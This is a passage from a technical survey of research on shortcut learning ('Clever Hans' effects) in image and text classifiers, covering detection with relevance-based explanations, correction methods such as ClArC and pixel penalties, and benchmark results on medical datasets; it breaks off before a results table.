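The last row is consistent with the earlier finding by Anders and colleagues that the grey border has little effect on average. When there is hardly any shortcut to remove, pruning only lowers accuracy.

Retraining the whole skin-lesion network on the clean pictures improved its accuracy on clean pictures but left its accuracy on pictures with plasters virtually unchanged. A network does not unlearn a feature just because a few thousand new pictures lack it. Retraining on a small dataset can also teach the network new shortcuts, whereas pruning can only reduce what the network responds to.

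The method also works on text. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The resulting language model classified 92.4% of ordinary test reviews correctly, but only 50% when every review ended with the sentence. After pruning with 2,000 clean reviews, it classified 90.1% of ordinary reviews correctly and 88.8% when every review ended with the sentence. The model had relied on the fragment "fine" inside "unrefined", and the shortcut did not develop when the researchers left out "unrefined".

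Pruning also has side effects. Linhardt and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises blond hair in celebrity photographs, using 200 clean pictures of each class. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After pruning, it recognised more of the blond people among men and people wearing neckties, but fewer among people in hats and in blurred pictures. The researchers suggest that the original network relied on weak clues, such as make-up, when the hair was hard to see. The clean set contained few such cases, so pruning removed those clues too. Pruning cannot distinguish a shortcut from a valid feature that is missing from the user's pictures.

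### Shortcuts passed on by foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that learned general features without task-specific labels, and train only a small classifier on top. A shortcut in the shared features can affect every classifier built on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found this in a model for medical images in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

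They trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a model that learned to match medical images with captions. The X-rays came from a large hospital collection without COVID-19 and a smaller GitHub collection that included patients with and without it. The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly classified 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as positive. That rate is imprecise because the test set contained only 25 such images, but they accounted for all the false positives. The researchers traced part of the problem to PubMedCLIP, which treated X-rays as similar because they carried similar written annotations.

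They found the same problem in CLIP, the general image model behind PubMedCLIP. It compared pictures of garbage trucks by the watermark that Anders and colleagues had found in ImageNet. A classifier for eight kinds of truck, built on CLIP, scored 85.0% on the original pictures and 80.5% when the watermark was added to every picture. The researchers then removed the feature maps that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP, and trained the classifier on what remained. It scored 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the watermark.

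This repair is nearly complete, but it covers only one artifact and one task. Kauffmann and colleagues report no such repair for the X-rays, or for a fish classifier whose underlying models attended to the people holding the fish. One of those models, BarlowTwins, fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on pictures with people. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the foundation model, since correcting each classifier repeats the work for every new task. But text is a valid feature for some tasks, such as reading road signs, and they did not measure how much removing it hurts performance on them.

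Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them in every model it examined for spotting unusual pictures. In the newer study, one detector of factory defects relied on fine pixel noise and missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking pictures, which smooths out the noise, it missed 26%. With the new shrinking method, blurring the input first raised the detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 0.80 to 0.93.

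### Several shortcuts in one model

Correcting one artifact can also make a model perform worse on images in which a different artifact misleads it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented this in 2023 in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Their benchmark UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object that often appears with the car. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that the usual tests would miss the problem if the second shortcut is unknown, because they check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts.

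*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for weakening several shortcuts at once, still described their interactions as unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation of these interactions in a simplified model where each feature casts a weighted vote. In one version, a feature that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training pictures gets a vote of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), and the model adds up the votes.

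Suppose that the shape of the animal agrees with the label "horse" or "not horse" in 90% of the training pictures, a source tag in 95% and hurdles in 80%. Their votes are 2.2, 2.9 and 1.4. The table shows the total vote for the correct answer when the shape is reliable. A negative total is an error.

| Picture | No correction | Hurdles corrected | Tag corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing misleads | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
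| Only the hurdles mislead | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Only the tag misleads | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Both mislead | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Correcting for the hurdles creates a new error on pictures in which only the tag is misleading. The tag has as much influence as before, but the model has lost the hurdles' accidental help in outweighing it. In this account, "increased reliance" on the other shortcut can simply mean that less evidence is left to oppose it.

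Alavi proves that, in this model, worst-group performance never drops as the corrections cover more shortcuts, although the performance of individual groups can. The worst group is safe once the valid feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so not every shortcut needs correcting, and it helps to start with the strongest. Here, correcting the tag alone is enough.

The same happened with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. Alavi corrected a ResNet-50 by training it on edited pictures with random backgrounds or watermarks. Correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, and correcting the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction, and 98.2%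 with both. The loss can be much larger. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, correcting four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups in which only the other four were misleading.

The theory did not fit a version with four shortcuts. Groups that it predicted would stay the same lost 8.5 points, because the valid feature was weak and the shortcuts had been making some predictions correct. The theory also assumes that the features are independent of one another within each class. Alavi states that AI tools helped to formulate the claims, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The proofs have passed an automated review and numerical checks, but would benefit from an independent reading.

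ClArC usually projects out one direction at a time, so the analysis suggests testing every combination of known artifacts after each correction, not just the corrected artifact. The guarantee for the worst group should apply to ClArC only if the direction v is accurate. It assumes that a correction removes only the shortcut's contribution to the prediction, but P-ClArC also destroyed most of the bird networks' accuracy on clean pictures.

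The order of corrections also affects what an audit can find. With eight shortcuts, randomising one rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcut in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the score revealed all eight. Editing tests like those on ImageNet should therefore record the score as well as the predicted class, and a search may have to resume after each correction.

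Alavi also found that accuracy can fall when edits accidentally alter the object itself, for example by replacing the bird along with the background while keeping the old label. When 5% of the accepted edits did this in the experiment that corrected only the background, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Networks that had all their shortcuts corrected tolerated more such errors. Auditing a small random sample of the accepted edits detected this kind of error every time.

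The augmentative version of ClArC (A-ClArC) can cause a similar error. If v for plasters partly encodes "mole", adding it to a melanoma's activations while keeping the label "melanoma" trains the network to discount valid evidence. Neither Alavi nor Bareeva and colleagues tested this. Pasting real plasters onto a sample of pictures and comparing the change in activations with v would show how large the risk is.

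## Clustering concepts instead of pixels, with tests on medical images (2022–2025)

The corrections described so far start from a known artifact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find artifacts they do not already know about. Their example is an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

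### Explanations and unsuspected artifacts

The researchers deliberately trained biased networks so that they would know which shortcut each one used. They used X-rays of hands (five age groups), X-rays of knees (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same artifact to test images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as biased if more than 85% switched to the artifact's class. A network counted as normal only if fewer than 10% switched for every artifact and class.

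They made heatmaps with four gradient-based methods, none of them LRP, and compared them using a visual similarity index that is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
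| Biased network on pictures with the artifact, against an ideal map that marks only the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Biased against normal network, on pictures with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Biased against normal network, on pictures without it | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The first row applies to an analyst who happens to look at the right pictures. The heatmaps mark a tag fairly well but hardly mark a blur. Even if a map did highlight the background, the analyst could not tell from it whether the network used the blur, the colour or something else there.

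The second row concerns false alarms. If a normal network's heatmaps resemble those of a biased one, the analyst may suspect a shortcut that does not exist. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal tag map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for biased ones (0.71), so a bright tag in such a heatmap is poor evidence that the network uses the tag.

The third row is the engineer's situation, in which none of the available pictures contain the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in this case, but their results leave this uncertain. Only one of the four methods, Guided Backprop, gave similar maps for networks with and without the shortcut. The other methods' maps differed considerably, and without a comparison between two normal networks, it is unclear how much of that difference the shortcut caused. In practice, the engineer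 would have no normal network to compare with.

The user study is more direct evidence. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible artifacts. The others gave biased networks a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough for the median rating to amount to a rejection. One kind, which listed the most influential training pictures, also lowered the median rating of normal networks to 3.

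Only the group that knew about the possible artifacts and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the biased networks, with a median of 2. TCAV scores measure how the output responds to a concept a person chose in advance. On the hand X-rays, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of biased and normal networks did not differ significantly.

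*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations on the same task. According to its subtitle, it reaches a milder conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which avoids part of the problem by searching the training set, where the affected pictures are. But pixel maps separate strategies mainly by location, and a blurred background has no fixed outline. Later methods from the research groups behind SpRAy therefore use hidden-layer relevances, which Anders and colleagues had already clustered.

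### Relevance for one concept at a time

Each channel in a convolutional layer responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Summing a channel's LRP relevance over all positions gives a single number for how much that pattern contributed to the prediction. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each picture becomes a list of 512 numbers. A source tag contributes to the same numbers whether it is on the left or the right.

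Channel scores are hard to interpret unless you know what each channel responds to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) provides two tools for this. The first, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), runs the backward pass through chosen channels only, setting the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero and then continuing to the pixels as usual.

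In the three-pixel network from the first section, hidden neurons A and B had relevances of 3 and 6, so the picture's list of concept relevances is (3, 6). If the backward pass goes only through A, the pixels get relevances of 2, 1 and 0, and the heatmap shows the horse. If it goes only through B, they get 0, −2 and 8, and the heatmap shows the tag. The two maps add up to the ordinary LRP map of 2, −1 and 8.

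The second tool, Relevance Maximization, illustrates a channel with the pictures in which it was most relevant to the prediction. It selects pictures by relevance instead of activation because a channel can be active without affecting the output.

Both tools treat each channel as one concept, but this is only approximately true. Some channels respond to several unrelated things, and several channels may respond to the same thing.

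### Typical strategies and outliers

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used these lists to describe what is normal for a class. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), computes the concept relevances ν of every training picture in class k and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

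Each term is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ, a shape Σ and a weight λ, and the weights add up to 1. Each cloud represents one typical strategy, called a prototype, which the researchers illustrate with the training picture nearest to the cloud's centre. For a new picture, the model gives the likelihood of its concept relevances. A low likelihood suggests that the network is using an unusual strategy. The difference ν − μ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For one flamingo photograph, the network relied more on water and less on red than in the nearest prototype.

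Suppose two channels matter for the class "horse", one for the animal's outline and one for printed text. The training pictures form one cluster around (0.8, 0.1) and another around (0.2, 0.7), both with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction.

| New picture | Nearest centre | Density relative to the centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.15) | (0.8, 0.1) | 78% | ordinary |
| (0.5, 0.4) | both equally far | 0.01% | warning |
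| (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.7) | 100% | ordinary |

The network recognises the third picture by its source tag. The picture triggers no warning, because relying on the tag is a common strategy for this class. The warnings therefore cover only unusual predictions, and somebody has to look at the prototypes to find an established shortcut.

Dreyer and colleagues found such a case in ImageNet. For the carton class, the concept most characteristic of the prototype was the watermark with Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues had reported. The outliers of the same class included a group of images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network recognised the cartons partly by the cats. Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the "tiger cat" class and buses in the "passenger car" class.

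Concept relevances can expose an artifact that has no outline, such as the blur that the heatmaps failed to reveal. Low-resolution pictures are common in some ImageNet classes, and the network had learned a "blur" concept that it used for milk cans and ties. The researchers noticed this when the network classified a blurry picture from another dataset as a "Windsor tie" and the picture matched that class's prototype. This is a single example, and the researchers did not sharpen or blur pictures to confirm the effect.

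They also compared relevances with plain activations by fitting one cloud to each of eight related animal classes and assigning held-out pictures to the most likely cloud. With VGG-16, 56% of the assignments were correct using relevances and 28% using each channel's highest activation. With EfficientNet-B0, the figures were 71% and 36%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Relevances separated the animal classes better than activations did, but an artifact within one class may be harder to separate.

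Compared with SpRAy, PCX adds a description of the main strategies as well as the unusual ones, a score for each new picture, and a list of the concepts that make it unusual. The user still has to choose the number of clouds, work out what the channels respond to, and decide whether a strategy is valid. The model also needs many pictures. With 512 channels, describing the shape of each cloud takes 131,328 separate numbers, while an ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

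### Reveal to Revise: a repeated cycle

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combined detection and correction in a cycle of four steps:

1. Find a suspicious strategy, either with SpRAy on hidden-layer relevances or by looking at what individual channels respond to, with CRP.
2. Label the affected pictures, fit the artifact's direction v and locate the artifact in each picture.
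3. Correct the network.
4. Test it on pictures with the artifact added, and start again if problems remain.

The second step, locating the artifact, saves the most manual work. The researchers compute a heatmap for the linear classifier, as Anders and colleagues had done for plasters. LRP starts in the hidden layer with the relevances a ∘ v, which multiply each activation by the matching entry of v. If a = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the relevances are 3 and 0, and their sum is the picture's artifact component. A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. The researchers can use the mask in a pixel penalty, or to cut out the artifact and paste it onto other pictures.

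The researchers applied the cycle to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions from ISIC 2019 and to 12,611 X-rays of children's hands in five age groups. The real artifacts were plasters, rulers and skin markings in the lesion pictures, and a lead letter "L" in the X-rays. Radiologists place the letter next to the hand to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a young child's hand, and the network could estimate age from it. The researchers also inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma pictures and 50% of the X-rays of the youngest group.

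CRP revealed the use of the "L", but SpRAy produced no cluster for it, probably because the letter is not confined to a small group of pictures. The letter's size indicates the age, and this size changes gradually across the dataset.

They then fine-tuned the last dense layers for ten epochs with each of four methods: the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues, Rieger's penalty (CDEP), P-ClArC and A-ClArC, although P-ClArC itself needs no training. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original test pictures, then on the same pictures with the artifact added.

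| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | Pixel penalty | CDEP | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster (real), VGG-16 | 80.1 / 71.5 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 80.2 / 72.3 | 80.3 / 73.0 | 78.4 / 73.1 |
| Plaster (real), ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 76.8 | 83.4 / 77.1 | 81.5 / 77.5 | 82.5 / 75.9 | 81.1 / 76.2 |
| Plaster (real), EfficientNet-B0 | 85.4 / 80.1 | 84.6 / 80.1 | – | 85.5 / 80.4 | 84.9 / 80.1 |
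| "L" (real), VGG-16 | 78.6 / 62.2 | 78.5 / 65.7 | 78.7 / 63.9 | 78.7 / 62.6 | 78.1 / 64.2 |
| "L" (real), ResNet-18 | 75.9 / 66.6 | 75.6 / 68.9 | 74.9 / 66.6 | 76.1 / 67.7 | 76.1 / 74.4 |
| "L" (real), EfficientNet-B0 | 78.1 / 73.6 | 78.0 / 74.3 | – | 77.9 / 74.0 | 77.7 / 72.9 |
| Text on lesions (inserted), VGG-16 | 86.9 / 19.1 | 85.4 / 32.4 | 86.9 / 18.9 | 85.4 / 19.1 | 88.9 / 21.0 |
| Text on lesions (inserted), ResNet-18 | 89.5 / 35.6 | 84.8 / 75.7 | 87.9 / 59.4 | 89.1 / 34.4 | 88.9 / 45.3 |
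| Text on lesions (inserted), EfficientNet-B0 | 90.8 / 30.2 | 89.8 / 65.9 | – | 90.5 / 29.8 | 87.3 / 79.4 |
| Text on X-rays (inserted), VGG-16 | 80.3 / 13.6 | 80.7 / 58.5 | 80.8 / 23.4 | 58.8 / 25.0 | 81.8 / 64.7 |
| Text on X-rays (inserted), ResNet-18 | 79.2 / 64.9 | 78.5 / 68.0 | 76.4 / 64.0 | 79.1 / 66.5 | 76.1 / 67.6 |
| Text on X-rays (inserted), EfficientNet-B0 | 81.4 / 60.3 | 81.6 / 65.5 | – | 81.3 / 61.1 | 77.0 / 64.9 |

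The inserted text lowered accuracy far more than the real artifacts did, and correcting it brought the largest gains. For plasters, the best method gained between 0.3 and 2.9 points. The test set has about 2,500 lesion pictures, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost one point, and the smaller gains may be due to chance. Some of the remaining loss may not come from a shortcut, because a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion.

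The pixel penalty was the most consistent method, improving results on affected pictures in eleven of the twelve settings. P-ClArC was almost ineffective against the text on lesions. Pahde and colleagues suggest that for VGG-16 the text signal was so strong that retraining the last layers could not teach the network to use other features.

The share of relevance that fell on the artifact was a poor guide to accuracy. On VGG-16, the pixel penalty cut the share on the plasters from 45.5% to 14.3%, but accuracy on images with plasters rose by only 2.9 points. On EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy on images with inserted text from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the share on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

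Finally, they ran the cycle three times on VGG-16 with the pixel penalty, keeping the earlier penalties in place. The columns show accuracy in percent.

| Corrected so far | With skin markings | With plasters | With rulers | Original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Skin markings | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Skin markings, plasters | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.7 |
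| All three | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 |

Scores for plasters and rulers each rose by about two to three points when the researchers corrected for that artifact, while scores for the other artifacts hardly changed. After the first round, SpRAy still showed a separate cluster of images with plasters, which disappeared once the researchers corrected for plasters. They found no new shortcuts during the process, but warn that retraining larger parts of a network might introduce some.

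### The 2025 study: finding the affected pictures

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extended the cycle to four medical datasets and focused on finding and labelling the affected images.

| Dataset | Task | Real artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, 25,331 pictures | type of skin lesion | plasters, rulers, skin markings, reflections | black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas |
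| HyperKvasir, 10,662 pictures of the digestive tract | disease or no disease | insertion tube, mainly without disease | timestamp in 10% of disease pictures |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | enlarged heart or not | pacemaker, mainly with an enlarged heart | extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | none | constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

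The relevances in a hidden layer can be arranged in a table with one row per picture and one column per channel. SpRAy groups similar rows, which gives sets of pictures. Grouping similar columns instead gives sets of channels that the network uses in the same way, such as several that all respond to rulers.

No single method found every artifact. With ResNet-50 on melanomas, SpRAy on pixel maps found the black circles, which are always in the same place. Images with rulers were scattered across the pixel plot but formed a clear cluster in a hidden layer. X-rays with extra brightness also formed a clear cluster, but no channels stood out, and the example images for the relevant channels did not reveal what they had in common. The researchers added a constant signal to half of the ECGs in one class, so the altered recordings formed a cluster but did not look like outliers. The channels that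 responded to the signal did stand apart from the others. PCX also found a prototype that relied on these channels and covered 50% of the recordings, the same share the researchers had altered. For pacemakers, SpRAy found a separate cluster, but PCX gave no clear prototype.

Pahde and colleagues report that their methods detected every artifact they considered. This does not answer Adebayo and colleagues, because the study did not test how often analysts without prior knowledge would spot an artifact. Pahde's team knew which artifacts they had inserted and which ones the literature had reported, so they could recognise the corresponding clusters. They also found patterns that were not on their list, such as a prototype for moles on red skin.

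Clustering usually finds only some of the affected pictures. To find the rest, the researchers fit a direction v to the known examples and rank all the other pictures by their artifact component v·a. A person checks the pictures at the top of the list, corrects their labels, and fits v again. For v, they use the weights of a linear classifier instead of the pattern CAV, because the aim is to separate pictures with the artifact from those without it.

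They scored the rankings by average precision, which is calculated by going down the list, recording at each affected picture the share of pictures so far that are affected, and averaging these shares. If the two affected pictures are at positions 1 and 4, the score is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75. Each cell below gives the score for the direction v, then for the best single channel, each at the layer where it scored highest.

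| Artifact | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster (real) | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.08 |
| Ruler (real) | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.24 |
| Pacemaker (real) | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Black circle (inserted) | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.50 |
| Timestamp (inserted) | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Brightness (inserted) | 1.00 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.77 |

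The vision transformer, a newer type of network, processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The researchers examined only its last layer, which may explain its low score for pacemakers. In the convolutional networks, the choice of layer strongly affected the scores. For pacemakers in VGG-16, the direction scored 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth.

A direction usually ranked the pictures much better than a single channel did, which suggests that networks tend to spread an artifact over many channels. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels, because pictures that ranked high for rulers, pacemakers and skin markings contained the artifact but had no label for it. However, the directions were fitted to existing labels, so the scores do not show how well the ranking works for a user who starts with the few pictures in one cluster.

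The researchers located artifacts as in the 2023 study and compared the masks with the true positions of the inserted artifacts. For timestamps, the two areas overlapped by up to 68% of their combined area. For the black circle, the overlap was at most 16%, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge.

### The 2025 study: correcting the networks

The study corrects only the inserted artifacts, although its introduction also describes mitigating real ones. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images, then on the same images with the artifact. The pixel penalty uses exact masks, and R-ClArC, the reactive version, corrects only some images.

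| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | Pixel penalty | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, VGG-16 | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 82 / 64 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| Black circle, ResNet-50 | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 86 / 76 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| Black circle, vision transformer | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 31 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
| Timestamp, VGG-16 | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 96 / 95 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
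| Timestamp, ResNet-50 | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 97 / 96 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| Timestamp, vision transformer | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 83 / 53 | – | 83 / 82 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| Brightness, ResNet-50 | 81 / 44 | – | 82 / 79 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| Brightness, vision transformer | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 31 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

On the convolutional networks, RR-ClArC came close to clean accuracy for timestamps and brightness, but less close for the black circle. P-ClArC again lowered clean accuracy, most severely for VGG-16 on skin lesions, and the reactive version avoided nearly all of that loss.

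For VGG-16, masks made automatically from heatmaps worked almost as well as exact ones, and accuracy with the black circle reached 73% with either kind. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 43% with automatic masks and 51% with exact ones.

The abstract's claim of success for vision transformers is too strong. All three versions of ClArC left the transformers almost as sensitive to the artifact as before. RR-ClArC reduced the slope along v to zero for all three artifacts, yet accuracy with the artifact rose by at most 6 points. The researchers had fitted the transformer's direction for the ranking on the last layer. If the correction also acted there, only a linear classifier remained above it, and removing the slope along v would have much the same effect as projecting v out. That would explain why RR-ClArC and P-ClArC gave nearly equal results. By that depth, the artifact has probably also shifted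 the activations along the directions that represent the affected class, and these corrections do not change activations along those directions. The pixel penalty, which does not depend on v, did better but also left a large gap.

Accuracy can hide a shortcut even on altered data. Adding the constant signal to every test recording lowered the ECG network's accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly reported a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the recordings without one, up from almost none. The pixel penalty, applied here to the first second of the recording, reduced this rate to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9%, and P-ClArC to 2%. All three left accuracy on clean recordings at 96%.

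## The 2026 comparison with little data and rare counterexamples

Most tests of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) came from its developers, and few compared it with correction methods from other lines of work. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a wider comparison. They corrected the same biased networks with projective ClArC (P-ClArC), Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) and three rival methods, using small datasets in which very few images contradict the shortcut. They also tested whether spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can supply the labels that most of these methods need.

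### Nine settings

Each of the five datasets has two classes and one artifact.

| Dataset | Classes | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright red square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | celebrity smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | celebrity blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | hospital, visible as a pink or purple cast |
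| Follicles | primordial or growing egg follicles | size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of class A has one value of the artifact, and 98% of class B has the other. In the asymmetric version, both values are equally common in class A, and only class B is unbalanced. Each version has 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, so a minority group has 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. The test sets are much larger, with 165 pictures in the smallest group of CelebA Blond and at least 400 per group in the other three datasets.

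Some of these artifacts vary in degree. Every Smiling picture has a watermark, for example, and only its opacity is linked to the class. The earlier ClArC experiments mostly used artifacts that a picture either has or lacks.

The Follicles pictures come from tests of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells around the egg and tend to be larger. Of the 1,507 pictures, 776 show small primordial follicles, 155 large primordial ones, 117 small growing ones and 459 large growing ones. A rule based on size alone would classify 82% of them correctly. Delzer and Bender used this dataset unchanged and set aside a tenth of the pictures for testing.

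Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per setting, from random starting weights, and kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. In four of the nine settings, the worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test pictures was below 10%. The two hair-colour networks reached about 40%. They think this is because gender is a more complex feature than a watermark's opacity or a background's brightness, and so harder to use as a shortcut.

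### The rival methods

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson developed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It assumes that a biased network has also learned the valid features, but that its last layer gives the artifact too much weight. DFR retrains only the last layer, using the same number of images from every group so that the artifact no longer predicts the label.

The smallest group determines how large this balanced set can be. With 8 pictures per group, the set has 32 pictures, while the last layer of a ResNet-18 with two classes has 1,026 adjustable numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using pictures that the network has not been trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures because they wanted every method to start from the same network and data. In most settings, the network already classified all 32 pictures correctly, so retraining had almost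 no errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues used on their bird photographs, trains the whole network for its weakest group instead of for the average picture. If L_g is the average loss in group g and n_g is the number of training pictures in the group, it aims for

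$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and C is a constant. The added term gives small groups more priority, because networks tend to generalise worse on them. In the symmetric settings, it is seven times as large for a group of 8 pictures as for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups at every step and gives more weight to those with a high loss so far.

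A network can also reduce the loss on 8 pictures by memorising them. Group DRO counters this with strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Researchers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks they had already trained, so like DFR it often had few errors to learn from.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing minority pictures. It needs a teacher, either a person or another network, that can identify a picture's class.

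1. For each picture, a generator makes a counterfactual, which is a copy with a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer.
2. The teacher decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual is "false". It joins the training set with the original label. Delzer and Bender discarded the true counterfactuals.
4. The network continues training on the enlarged set.

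In symmetric Squares, dark squares usually have a bright background. Suppose a picture has a square of brightness 0.2 and a background of 0.8, and the network uses only the background. The smallest change that flips its answer is to darken the background to just below 0.5. The square is still dark, so the teacher still labels it "dark square", and the training set gains a dark square on a dark background, of which it originally had only 8.

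The generator has to change what the network uses while keeping the picture realistic. Delzer and Bender used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which Bender co-developed. It keeps the changes realistic with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It changes only one feature in each counterfactual, and a different one in later counterfactuals of the same picture.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, that the choice of generator matters a great deal. On symmetric Camelyon17, three older generators left the average group accuracy (AGA) at 48% to 55%, no better than the uncorrected network's 55%, while the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer raised it to 79%. On symmetric Smiling, however, one of the older generators did as well as the new one.

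CFKD needs no examples of the artifact. It can work even when the correlation is perfect, so that the minority groups are empty, a case Bender and colleagues tested on Squares and Smiling. DFR and Group DRO need pictures from every group, and ClArC needs at least one class that has pictures both with and without the artifact.

### Accuracy with true group labels

In the main experiment, Delzer and Bender gave DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC the true group label of every picture. They continued training the networks after P-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues had not done. The table gives the AGA on the test pictures in percent, and the last row is the unweighted mean of the nine settings.

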